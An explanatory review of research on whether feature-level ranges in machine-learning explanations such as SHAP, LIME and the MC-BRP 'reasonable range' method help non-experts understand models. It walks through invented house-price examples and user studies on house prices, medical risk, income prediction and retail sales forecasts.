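# Do feature-level ranges help non-experts understand a machine-learning model?

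## What feature-level ranges show and how understanding is measured

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases how to turn inputs into an output, such as a price, a diagnosis or a sales forecast. Most models are too complicated for anyone to read directly, so researchers have built tools to explain each output. Many of these tools draw a bar for each input. Some also draw an interval, which might show the input's normal values or the uncertainty around the bar. A feature-level range is any interval shown for a single input. Designers who add these ranges usually hope they will help people without machine-learning training understand the model better. Whether the ranges help depends on what they represent and on what researchers count as understanding.

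### One house, two features

In an invented example, a model estimates the selling price of a house from its floor area and age. These inputs are the model's features, and the output is its prediction. The average prediction over many houses, called the baseline, is 300,000 euros. For a 45-year-old house of 120 square metres, the prediction is 325,000 euros. An explanation method divides the 25,000-euro difference between the two features, with plus 40,000 for floor area and minus 15,000 for age. Each of these amounts is a feature's contribution, or attribution, and usually appears on screen as a contribution bar whose length and direction show the amount. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes a waterfall plot, in which each bar starts where the previous one ended, so the bars run from the average prediction to the prediction for this case.

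A contribution is always measured against the baseline, so the 40,000 is neither what the floor area is worth nor how much an extension would add to the price.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed the most widely known way of computing contributions, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method starts at the baseline, as if nobody knew anything about the house, and reveals the features one at a time. Suppose floor area comes first and lifts the prediction to 342,000, after which age brings it down to 325,000. That order credits floor area with 42,000 and age with minus 17,000. With age first, the prediction might drop to 287,000 before floor area lifts it by 38,000. The two orders disagree because in this model the effect of one feature depends on the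 other. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives 40,000 and minus 15,000. In general form, the contribution φᵢ of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every group S of the other features, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group S comes before feature i. Contributions computed this way are additive: baseline plus contributions equals the prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

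A feature that hasn't been revealed yet still needs a value, and the software usually fills it in with values from a sample of other houses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that Lundberg and Lee's proof of a unique answer holds only once v is fixed, and that the choice of v affects the result. The exact sum also takes a lot of computation. With d features, there are 2^(d−1) groups to try for each one, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. With 20 features, that is more than half a million groups for each feature. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore work from samples, and a second run can give different bars.

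LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is an older method, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original. It then fits a simple linear formula to those weighted predictions, keeps only a few features, and uses the formula's coefficients as the bars. For numerical features, the usual software first divides the values into bins. The formula describes the model only for cases close to this house, and if the model is far from linear even there, the formula may not describe it faithfully. LIME's weighting also does not guarantee local accuracy, so the bars need not add up to the prediction.

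### The kinds of range

For the same house, at least five different intervals can appear next to "floor area", and a sixth can describe the price. The numbers are again invented.

| Kind of range | What the display shows | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Value range: observed or normal values | 70 to 160 m² | Most houses in the data have a floor area in this span |
| Value range: values that keep the prediction | 113 to 127 m² | With age unchanged, the prediction stays within 15,000 of 325,000 |
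| Value range: counterfactual interval | 133 to 150 m² | With age unchanged, the prediction rises above 350,000 |
| Contribution range: uncertainty | +25,000 to +55,000 | The computed contribution of +40,000 could be off by this much |
| Contribution range: variation | +31,000 to +48,000 | The lowest and highest contribution over several runs or models |
| Prediction interval | 290,000 to 360,000 | The selling price probably falls in this span |

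Computing a counterfactual interval requires a model, while an observed range requires only a table of past houses. Older counterfactual methods return a single altered house that would get a different prediction. The interval methods presented to users in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) instead return a lower and an upper bound for each feature.

The two contribution ranges look alike and are easy to confuse. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) treats each contribution as an unknown quantity and computes a credible interval for it, which contains the contribution with, say, 95% probability under the method's assumptions. The interval's width depends on how many altered cases the method has tried. By the paper's formula, halving the width takes about four times as many cases, and with unlimited cases the width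 shrinks to zero. So a narrow range means that trying more cases would probably change the estimated contribution very little, but it is no evidence that the model is good at pricing houses.

Explanations can vary when the work is repeated, and it matters which step is repeated. Hwang and colleagues distinguish rerunning the explanation on one fixed model from retraining the model and explaining it again. In their opening example, a model rejects Alice's loan application with high confidence. One SHAP run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top features. Another run on the same model and application ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest, even though the prediction is unchanged.

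Suppose a screen shows a short line with a dot on it beside "floor area", without units. The line could represent any of the first five rows of the table, and each wrong guess leads to a different mistake. A reader who takes the observed range of 70 to 160 for the values that keep the prediction will conclude that the model gives a flat-sized house and a large one the same price. A reader who takes the counterfactual interval for a normal range will think that the house at 120 is abnormally small or that its floor area was mistyped. A reader may take the uncertainty range of 25,000 to 55,000 for the amount that more floor space would add to the price, when it concerns the floor space the house already has. Someone who takes variation between reruns for doubt about the price will distrust a prediction that was identical every time. A prediction interval drawn too close to one bar makes that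 feature look responsible for all the uncertainty in the price.

Three of the ranges are in square metres and three are in euros, so printing the units would rule out some of these errors. It would not help readers distinguish between ranges in the same unit.

Readers cannot tell what an interval represents just from seeing it drawn or from the type of chart. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, uses bar charts for single importance scores and box plots for the distribution of a score. That convention is of little help to a reader who has never seen a box plot, and even people who have seen one commonly misread error bars.

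### Measures with right answers, and measures without

Objective understanding means performance on questions that have right answers. Some questions only require reading the explanation, such as which feature raised the price most. Others require predicting the model's behavior. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees one case with its output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed input. Some studies reverse the second task, so that people must give an input that would produce a stated output, such as the floor area that would raise a house's predicted price above 350,000.

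Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, score such tasks numerically. In their first experiment, lay people guessed what a model would predict for a New York apartment, saw the prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The simulation error is the distance between the guess and the prediction, and the deviation is the distance between the prediction and the person's final estimate. If the model predicts 325,000 for the invented house, someone who guesses that it will predict 310,000 and then settles on 330,000 as the price has a simulation error of 15,000 and a deviation of 5,000.

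Being able to simulate a model is decent evidence that someone has understood it, but much weaker evidence that they will use it well. Participants who saw the workings of a two-feature model had the lowest simulation error, yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Those who saw a model's workings were also less likely to correct its inflated price for an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Further experiments in the same paper suggest that information overload was the cause, because the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Gajos and Glassman, with co-authors at Harvard, found that how well people could predict an AI's decisions from its explanations did not indicate how well they would perform on actual decision tasks with its help.

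Estimating the true price is a different task. Röber and colleagues ask participants to do this while showing them the model's prediction, and treat a smaller error as a sign that they understand the model better. But a participant can get a small error by copying a good prediction. In a separate block of the study, participants guess the prediction without seeing it, which is closer to simulation.

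Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often people follow the model or hand the decision to it. One common measure, weight of advice, compares a person's first estimate with their final one. A person who starts at 300,000, sees the prediction of 325,000 and ends at 315,000 has moved 15,000 of a possible 25,000, a weight of 0.6. Because high reliance is good only if the advice is good, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reserves "appropriate reliance" for telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Researchers who take this distinction seriously usually collect an answer before showing the advice, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model persuaded a person or the person already agreed with it.

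Trust, by contrast, is self-reported, usually on a rating scale. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines it as "perceived confidence in a system's competence". Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting the model in general. Confidence is also a rating, and researchers have to specify whether participants are rating their confidence in their own answer or in the model's.

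People's ratings of a model only loosely match how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of advice from language models, found that stated trust correlated with following the advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Participants who trusted the system less also made more use of the underlying evidence. In the apartment experiment, people reported a quarter of a point more confidence, on a five-point scale, in the clear two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but they deviated from both models' predictions by the same amount.

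### Why trust can rise while understanding does not

An explanation can reassure people even if it tells them nothing. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and their co-authors gave 30 people a prototype food recommender with no explanation, a real explanation, or an empty one that looked like a justification but conveyed no information. People reported similar levels of trust with the empty and real explanations. The study was small, with 30 people in three groups, and similar averages in groups of that size do not prove equality. Still, the result makes a rise in trust hard to interpret on its own.

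Contribution bars add another problem because they are easy to read one at a time. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, showed non-technical users a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and cells shaded by SHAP contribution. Across a moderated study with 40 participants and an online one with 107, people rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. The proposed cause is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. SHAP bars name the parts but hide their interactions. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports that readers also wrongly believed Shapley contributions showed them what to change to get a different outcome.

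Studies that collect only ratings cannot show whether people's understanding actually improved. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model to accompany explanation charts raised perceived understanding and perceived trust together. People may have learned something, but a persuasive text that taught them nothing would produce the same pattern.

The reverse case matters more for ranges, since they often exist to show doubt. If the contribution of age is shown as a bar at minus 15,000 with an uncertainty range from minus 35,000 to plus 5,000, a reader who sees only the bar will be sure that age lowered the price, while one who sees the range should be less sure, because it includes zero. Slack and colleagues give a real example from data used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. With 100 altered cases, the intervals overlap and leave it unclear which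 feature matters most, but with 2,000 it becomes clear. Someone who reports low confidence after looking at the 100-case chart has read it correctly, yet a study that scores confidence alone would record that reader as a failure of the design.

### Lay readers and domain experts

Non-experts, meaning people without machine-learning training, are either lay readers, who usually don't know the field where the model is used, or domain experts, who know it well. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists clinicians, energy traders and road-safety managers as domain experts, and distinguishes them from data analysts and data scientists. An estate agent can see at once that 70 to 160 square metres is an ordinary range of house sizes and not a set of price limits, but may not know what a credible interval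 is. Domain expertise should therefore help more with value ranges than with contribution ranges, though this is an inference and few studies compare the two.

Expertise may not protect against misplaced trust either. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations of a crime-prediction system on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay users. Explanations combining text and graphics raised the officers' stated trust without improving their decisions. This is weak evidence at most, because the 12 officers were spread over four versions of the display. Other research on experts is also limited. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers.

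## Contribution bars without ranges in a house-price study

A range around a contribution can only help a reader who understands the contribution, so it matters how well people read plain bars. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested this with plots that showed SHAP contributions to predicted house prices without ranges. Most participants could find the most important feature, but with a bar chart they correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about direction and addition.

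### Three plots and nine questions

The researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees on 1970s census data about housing around Boston. The model used 12 features, including the crime rate, the number of rooms and the tax rate. They picked two houses at random and drew each house's SHAP contributions in three ways. The bar chart puts contributions that raise the price to the right of a zero line and those that lower it to the left. The waterfall plot joins the same bars end to end. The force plot lines up the contributions on one horizontal strip, with those that raise the price on one side and those that lower it on the other, meeting at the prediction.

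The analysis covered 267 people recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree and with varying knowledge of AI. Each person saw two of the three plots, each for a different house, and answered nine questions about each plot. Two basic questions were about importance, such as which feature contributed most. Four were about direction, or whether a feature raised or lowered the price. The other three were about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features. All nine have right answers, but they test whether people understand the explanation, which Collaris and colleagues use as a stand-in for understanding the model.

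### Accuracy by plot and type of question

Collaris and colleagues analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of a correct answer. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the log-odds are x = ln(p / (1 − p)), and therefore

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For a basic question with the bar chart, the estimated log-odds are 1.94, a probability of about 87%. A direction question lowers the log-odds by 2.18, to −0.24, or about 44%. An additivity question lowers them by 1.98, to −0.04, or about 49%. On basic questions, replacing the bar chart with the force plot lowers the log-odds by 0.74, to 1.20, or about 77%. The remaining combinations need an extra term because the gap between two plots depends on the type of question. For the force plot on direction questions, this term is +0.74, which cancels the plot's disadvantage.

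The table applies the same arithmetic to every combination, for a participant of average ability. The last row shows what blind guessing would score.

| Plot | Basic | Direction | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |
| Guessing | 25% | about 16% | about 10% |

The guessing rates depend on the question format. A guesser has a 25% chance on a question with four options and one right answer. Other questions asked people to tick every box that applied. Four boxes allow 16 combinations, so a guesser is right about 6% of the time, and a box for each of the 12 features allows 4,096. People did much better than guessing on all three types of question, and the lower guessing rates explain little of the drop from 87% to 44%. If people either know an answer or guess blindly, then with the bar chart they knew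 about 83% of the basic answers, 34% of the direction answers and 43% of the additivity answers.

The waterfall plot is designed to show additivity, but its lead of 56% to 49% on questions about additivity was not statistically significant. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized differences, so a small benefit remains possible. People who saw the waterfall plot second, after practising on another plot, showed a hint of such a benefit. The force plot did worst when people saw it first. Its horizontal layout may be part of the reason, since the other two plots stack their bars vertically.

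The standard waterfall plot oddly runs from bottom to top, and the standard force plot, also oddly, puts price-raising features on the left. Collaris and colleagues reversed these directions and repeated the study with 279 new participants. Scores fell only slightly overall, and they also fell for the bar chart, which the researchers had not changed, so the new sample is a more likely cause than the new designs. The force plot's disadvantage seemed to shrink, but the evidence was weak.

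Scores varied more between participants than between plots. The regression estimates that someone one standard deviation below average would answer about 73% of the basic questions correctly with the bar chart, and someone one standard deviation above average about 95%. The traits the researchers measured did not explain who did well. Visual skill made no detectable difference. In the combined sample of 546, people who reported more knowledge of AI found the plots more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. These results suggest that designers cannot count on readers who call themselves good with charts to read the plots correctly. They do not show that training is useless, because both traits were self-reported and the visual-skill items asked about habits such as graphing data.

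Printing the numbers may help more than rearranging the bars. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran studies in which 818 non-experts saw loan decisions explained by SHAP, LIME and three other tools. People understood the decisions better when the display printed each contribution's value. The test questions covered whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards yes or no, so the benefit is in reading the explanation. Better understanding was also associated with lower trust, largely because people noticed that the models were biased.

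### Mistaking a contribution for the effect of a change

Question 6, one of the direction questions in the house-price study, asked whether the predicted price would rise, fall or stay the same if a given feature increased, with "cannot tell" as a fourth option. The correct answer was "cannot tell", but 91% of participants said the price would rise or fall. At most 9% were therefore right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which means that people shared a mistaken belief.

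A SHAP contribution describes the feature's present value, not the effect of changing it. The predictions of a model built from decision trees can level off or turn down as a feature increases, so the bar does not show which way the predicted price would move. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people answered from common sense, for instance that more crime lowers house prices. That may be true of real houses without being true of this model, and a bar that matches common sense will seem to confirm it. A counterfactual interval would give readers the information they wrongly took from the bar.

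Question 6 also lowers the average for the direction questions. The other three average between 55% and 60% with the bar chart. So people could often tell whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted price, and many of their errors came from inferring more than the bar showed.

Question 8, about additivity, asked for a minimal set of features, from the 12 available, that would put the price above a stated amount. The score was low probably because many participants missed the word "minimal". When the researchers ignored that requirement, 52% of the answers were correct, in line with the other additivity questions. They also repeated their analysis without questions 6 and 8, and the comparison between the plots stayed much the same.

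The answer key for this kind of question is approximate because it treats each contribution as a fixed amount that a reader can add or leave out. For the invented house in the previous section, the baseline plus the contribution of floor area comes to 340,000 euros, but the model predicts 342,000 when given only the floor area, a difference caused by SHAP's averaging. A participant who adds up the bars correctly has therefore learned how the explanation works, but has only roughly predicted what the model would do.

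Xuan, Small and colleagues had documented the same kind of over-reading in 2024, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed four types of explanation for models that predict disease risk to 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", but the explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. One explanation was a feature-importance chart. Its bars showed how much the model relied on each feature across all patients, but not whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, so they carried less information than SHAP bars for a single prediction.

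With the importance chart, 68% of participants correctly judged the statement that they could judge from it. Many of them also accepted or rejected statements that the chart didn't give enough information to judge, such as that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. Participants were best at recognising that information was missing when they read counterfactual explanations written as text, but only 39% did so, and they did significantly worse with the importance chart. People who misread the chart in this way were also more confident than those who recognised its limits.

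Some of this may come from the test. People tend to assume that a quiz question has an answer, and participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions on average, although it was the correct answer to four. The same reluctance could have affected question 6 in the house-price study. This reluctance doesn't explain as easily why the people who were wrong felt more certain, which suggests that many of them believed the chart showed the answer.

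People may still read too much into a chart that includes the missing information. Xuan and colleagues also tested a map that directly shows how the prediction changes as two features vary while the others stay fixed. In their study, 85% of participants read the map correctly, but many then concluded that its two features were the most important ones, which it did not show. A value range on a single feature could lead to the same mistake, because readers may assume that the designer chose to show that feature for its importance.

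### Charts, text and the meaning of the numbers

If people misread charts, a written explanation might work better. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested charts and text on 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. They read about fictitious patients whose risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer had been estimated by QCancer, a tool for family doctors. Each person saw SHAP charts and either charts or text from a simpler method called Occlusion-1.

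Occlusion-1 changes one feature at a time to the value of a healthy baseline patient and records how far the prediction moves:

contribution of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

Here f(x) is the patient's predicted risk. In one example, the model predicted a risk of 31.9% for a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had trouble swallowing. Without the trouble swallowing, it would have predicted 1.1%, so that symptom's contribution is 30.8 percentage points. Her age's contribution, calculated the same way, is 28.7 points. Each number is easy to put into words, but the numbers do not add up to the prediction. The six contributions on the display sum to 108 points, more than three times her total risk. SHAP contributions do add up, but Rago and colleagues could not find a short and faithful way to put them into words, so they tested SHAP only as a chart.

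Across four patients, 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature at least three times. Far fewer knew what the percentages in the explanations measured. Asked to pick the right definition from four options, the public chose correctly about 32% of the time for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1, while the students did so 24% of the time for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1. Only the students' score for Occlusion-1 was reliably above the 25% expected from guessing, even though every explanation on the previous page had come with a description of how to read the numbers.

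The researchers concede that the definitions may have been too difficult to tell apart. Even so, the pattern matches the house-price study, where people could find the longest bar but had trouble interpreting its length. This also matters for ranges, because a reader who does not know what 30.8 points measures will not know what an interval from 25 to 36 around it measures.

Members of the public thought they understood text better than charts. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their understanding of the written Occlusion-1 explanations at 6.55, compared with 5.49 for the same explanations as charts and 5.62 for SHAP charts. The students rated the two Occlusion-1 formats about equally. It is unknown whether text improved anyone's actual understanding, because the researchers pooled charts and text when they analysed the definition question.

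Later work has added little on that point. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds generated text to SHAP charts to relate the numbers to the reader's situation. Lay participants rated this text clearer than generic explanatory text, while doctors saw only a marginal difference. The study had only seven participants and measured how well they felt they understood the explanations.

Legal experts have also asked for text. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), lawyers and legal scholars considered how a bank might explain a rejected loan application to a customer. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. Eight of the nine saw SHAP charts for individual decisions. One found them "too difficult for me", two thought they could mislead, and others would have preferred plain writing. Still, most said the charts had helped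 them understand the decision to some degree. One thought a customer could use them to see what to ask about, even without fully understanding them.

These experts knew the law on automated decisions well. That did not prepare them to read a SHAP chart, but it may have helped them question one. One participant suspected that a chart of the model's overall behaviour was misleading about whether moving money from savings to a checking account would improve the chance of getting credit. This person was at least wary of the inference that almost everyone made in question 6. The study had too few participants, and no questions with right answers, so it cannot show whether legal experts generally read the charts better than lay people.

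### Bars beside the model's stated confidence

The evidence so far shows what people get wrong when they look at contribution bars, but not what they would have believed without them. *Why not both?* (2025) compares people who saw contribution charts with people who did not. Online workers in the United States guessed whether a person earned more than 100,000 dollars, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw its probability, such as 84%. A third saw both, plus how often the model correctly identified people in each income group. A fourth saw all of this plus SHAP charts for the individual and for the model as a whole. The probability expresses uncertainty about the model's output, so it is related to the prediction interval and is not a feature-level range.

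After 16 main trials, participants answered nine questions about the model. In the group with SHAP charts, 64.3% correctly named the most influential feature for a particular person. Nobody in the other three groups did. Guessing would normally produce a few right answers, so people without the charts must have shared a wrong idea of what drove the model. The paper gives 120 participants in its abstract but 112 in its methods section. The percentage fits 112, since four equal groups would have 28 people each, and 18 of 28 is 64.3%.

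The group with charts also did better at predicting the model's output and at choosing which change to a person's details would reverse it. This seems to conflict with question 6, where people drew conclusions about changes that the bars did not support, but the tasks differed. Question 6 covered a single house and had an answer that nobody could work out, while the income study gave people 28 cases, including practice, that showed how the model treated different ages, occupations and marital statuses. Seeing many cases can give people a fair idea of what a change would do, which a bar for one case does not show.

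Part of the advantage may also come from how the researchers selected the SHAP group. Only this group received an introduction to the charts and had to answer at least two of three questions about them correctly to take part. The study therefore shows what people can learn from contribution bars after more training and screening than most users of a finished product will get.

The SHAP group understood the model better but did not make better decisions. They were no better at spotting the model's mistakes, and adding the charts to the stated probability did not make final answers more accurate. When both the participant and the model were confident, the SHAP group became less accurate after seeing the model's advice. The researchers suggest that the charts encouraged people to rely on the model too much. The drop was small and appeared in one of many subgroup comparisons, so it may be due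 to chance.

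## Ranges that explain a wrong sales forecast

A contribution bar shows how a model arrived at a prediction, whether right or wrong, which may be why SHAP charts did not help people in the income study spot the model's mistakes. Analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a large retailer in the Netherlands, wanted to know why a store's sales forecast was badly wrong. *Contrastive Explanations for Large Errors in Retail Forecasting Predictions* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) presents a method built for them that gives each important feature a "reasonable range". This range is a counterfactual interval, meant to contain the values with which the model's forecast would have been close to the real sales.

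Forecasting errors are expensive for a grocer. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) explains that ordering too much wastes perishable stock and ordering too little leaves shelves empty. Ahold Delhaize was using simple models and considering more complex ones, but analysts were reluctant to adopt a model they could not inspect. Lucic and her co-authors also had in mind earlier experiments in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster.

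### How the method computes a range

The method is called MC-BRP, for Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions. "Monte Carlo" means that it tries many random values. The model it explains uses many small decision trees to forecast a store's sales over four weeks from 45 features. The researchers trained the model on data from 2010 to 2013 and tested it on 12,239 cases from the next two years. Each case is one store in one four-week period.

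MC-BRP first decides which errors are large, by comparing each one with all the others. If Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the errors, an error is large when

error > Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

If a quarter of the forecasts miss by less than 20,000 euros and three quarters by less than 60,000, the threshold is 60,000 + 1.5 × 40,000 = 120,000 euros. In the retailer's real data, 4% of forecasts had errors above the threshold. A forecast with an error below it counts as reasonable, meaning only that the error was not unusually large for this model.

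LIME then picks the five features that matter most to the forecast. Lucic and colleagues considered LIME insufficient on its own because it picked almost the same features for bad forecasts as for reasonable ones. For example, advertising costs took 18.8% of the top-five places in forecasts with large errors and 18.7% in the others. The paper reports these as percentages of forecasts, but the listed figures add up to about 95%, so they must be percentages of places. The comparison ignores the size and direction of the features' contributions, which may have differed between the two groups. A more basic problem is that LIME explains a prediction without using the real sales figure, so it has no information about the error.

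For each of the five features, MC-BRP draws 10,000 random values from the span that is ordinary among reasonably predicted cases, running from Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) of that feature's values. It puts each value into a copy of the badly predicted case and runs the model again. If the new prediction is within the large-error threshold of the real sales, the method keeps the copy. From the kept copies it takes the feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports

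reasonable range = [μ − σ, μ + σ]

It also computes the correlation between the feature and the new predictions and turns the result into a short phrase, such as "As input increases, sales increase".

The method varies a store's inputs but keeps its real sales figure fixed. If a store used 9,628 contract hours, the method compares the model's prediction for a copy with 5,000 hours against what the store sold with 9,628. The range therefore contains inputs for which the model would have predicted roughly what this store sold, but it does not show where the model is accurate in general.

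It also means nobody can compute the range until the sales are in, so the range cannot warn an analyst in advance. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) sets the harder task of judging a forecast's likely error before the outcome is known. In one example, the forecast was that a household would use 175 kilowatt-hours of electricity in a week. The written explanation described this forecast as reasonably trustworthy, with a margin of 25 either way, but the household used 208.

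### A store with five values out of range

Lucic and colleagues illustrate the method with the store below. The last column shows how many standard deviations the store's value is from the middle of the range. It is calculated from their figures and was not part of the explanation.

| Feature | Store's value | Reasonable range | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140 to 6,565 | 3.5 |
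| Advertising costs | 18,160.7 | 8,290 to 15,322 | 1.8 |
| Number of transactions | 97,332 | 51,219 to 75,600 | 2.8 |
| Total headcount | 226 | 95 to 153 | 3.5 |
| Floor surface | 2,013.6 | 972 to 1,725 | 1.8 |

All five values are above their ranges, and sales tend to increase with each of the five inputs. A reader may conclude that the forecast was probably too high, and that a lower value for, say, contract hours would have brought it closer to the real sales.

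The sales might be unusual rather than the store, so 9,628 isn't necessarily a typing error. Suppose a price war cut what customers spent per visit at a large but otherwise ordinary store. MC-BRP could still return ranges typical of smaller stores, because those inputs lead the model to predict such low sales.

It also doesn't follow that the manager should cut contract hours to 6,565. The trend describes the model's predictions, although the display's wording is about "sales". In the house-price study, people inferred a direction that the bars did not give. Here the display gives a direction for the prediction, and its wording encourages people to assume that the shop's actual sales would move the same way. Whether more advertising really raises sales is a separate question, and researchers have rarely tested explanations of this kind against such real effects. According to *Auditing World-Model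 Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026), no known earlier study checked the explanation of a demand forecast against a measured effect of prices or promotions.

The method relies on the assumption that large errors come from unusual feature values. This is reasonable to expect of models built from decision trees, because they do not extrapolate beyond their training data. *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024) reports that such a model's weather forecasts tend to be less accurate when an important feature is outside its range in the training data.

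The assumption holds only loosely in the retail data. Lucic and colleagues found that all five values were out of range in 48% of the cases with large errors, but also in 24% of the cases with reasonable predictions. Since only 4% of forecasts had large errors, a forecast with all five values out of range had roughly an 8% chance of a large error, about double the overall rate. An analyst who took five out-of-range values as proof of a bad forecast would therefore usually be wrong.

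### Where the limits mislead

The column headed "reasonable range" gives one standard deviation either side of the mean. That covers about 68% of a normal distribution and 58% of a uniform one, so the range leaves out many values that the method accepted. Its ends are not limits between good and bad predictions, though the heading makes them look that way.

The range shown for contract hours, 4,140 to 6,565, extends one standard deviation (about 1,210) either side of the mean (about 5,350). If the accepted values were spread evenly, they ran from about 3,250 to 7,450 hours. The model would then have made a reasonable prediction with 7,000 hours, even though that is well outside the range shown. The store's 9,628 hours would be too high either way. On the same assumption, its advertising costs and floor surface would be only about 1% above the highest accepted values, but a reader of the table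 can't tell that these were much closer to being accepted than the contract hours.

Showing the five ranges together can also mislead readers. The published pseudocode changes one feature in each copy of the store and keeps the other four as they were, but readers will naturally think that all five values should be inside their ranges.

Changing all five features at once could overcorrect the forecast. Suppose a store sold 1 million euros' worth of goods, the forecast was 1.3 million, and an error above 120,000 counts as large. Moving contract hours into their range lowers the forecast by 250,000 euros, to 1.05 million, which is reasonable. Moving the number of transactions instead has the same effect. Moving both could lower the forecast to 800,000 euros, which is 200,000 too low and again a large error. Some other methods compute ranges that are guaranteed to hold when several features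 change together, but MC-BRP does not guarantee this.

The pseudocode can't be exactly what the researchers ran. It pools the kept copies for all five features and computes every mean and standard deviation from that pool. Each copy changes only one feature, so at most one feature can be changed in more than half of the pool, and the other four keep the store's own value in at least half. A value that makes up at least half of a set is always within one standard deviation of the mean, so at least four of the store's five values would have to be inside their ranges. In the example, all five are outside.

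The researchers most likely computed each range only from the copies in which that feature had changed. If so, each range is valid on its own, with the other four features at their original values. The researchers may instead have changed several features at once, but even then some combinations of values inside the ranges could give a bad prediction.

### Whether people could use the ranges

*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022), a doctoral thesis by the paper's first author, gives the fullest account of the user study. The study had 75 participants, of whom 44 saw MC-BRP explanations and 31 saw none. Some worked for the retailer, as data scientists, human resource strategists or senior executives, and others were researchers at the University of Amsterdam, so many of the participants were not laypeople. Everyone began with a short tutorial on predictive modelling,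 a plot of predicted against actual sales, and a pie chart showing that 4% of predictions had large errors.

Participants saw the explanation only as a table like the one above, with each value printed next to its range. Comparing 9,628 with 6,565 requires no skill with charts, so the results are weak evidence of how people would read the same ranges on a graph. A graph might have made it easier to see how far each value was from its range.

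In two forward-simulation questions, participants decided whether a store's prediction would have a large error. In one counterfactual question, they said how the inputs should change to get a reasonable prediction. The 2019 paper covers the first 42 people to see the explanations, who got 84.5% of the forward answers and 76.2% of the counterfactual answers right. The thesis adds two participants. Of these 44 people, 37 (84.1%) got each forward question right and 33 (75.0%) got the counterfactual question right, although the thesis's conclusion still gives the older figures.

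Most people could evidently use the table to answer these questions. It is much harder to tell how much the ranges improved their understanding of the model, because the control group never answered the same questions. Lučić had planned to ask the control group too, but some of the retailer's staff found the questions confusing when she tried them with no explanation or with LIME explanations. She worried that confused participants would rate the model differently, so she instead showed the control group the inputs and the outcome and asked whether they had enough information to tell why the error was or wasn't large.

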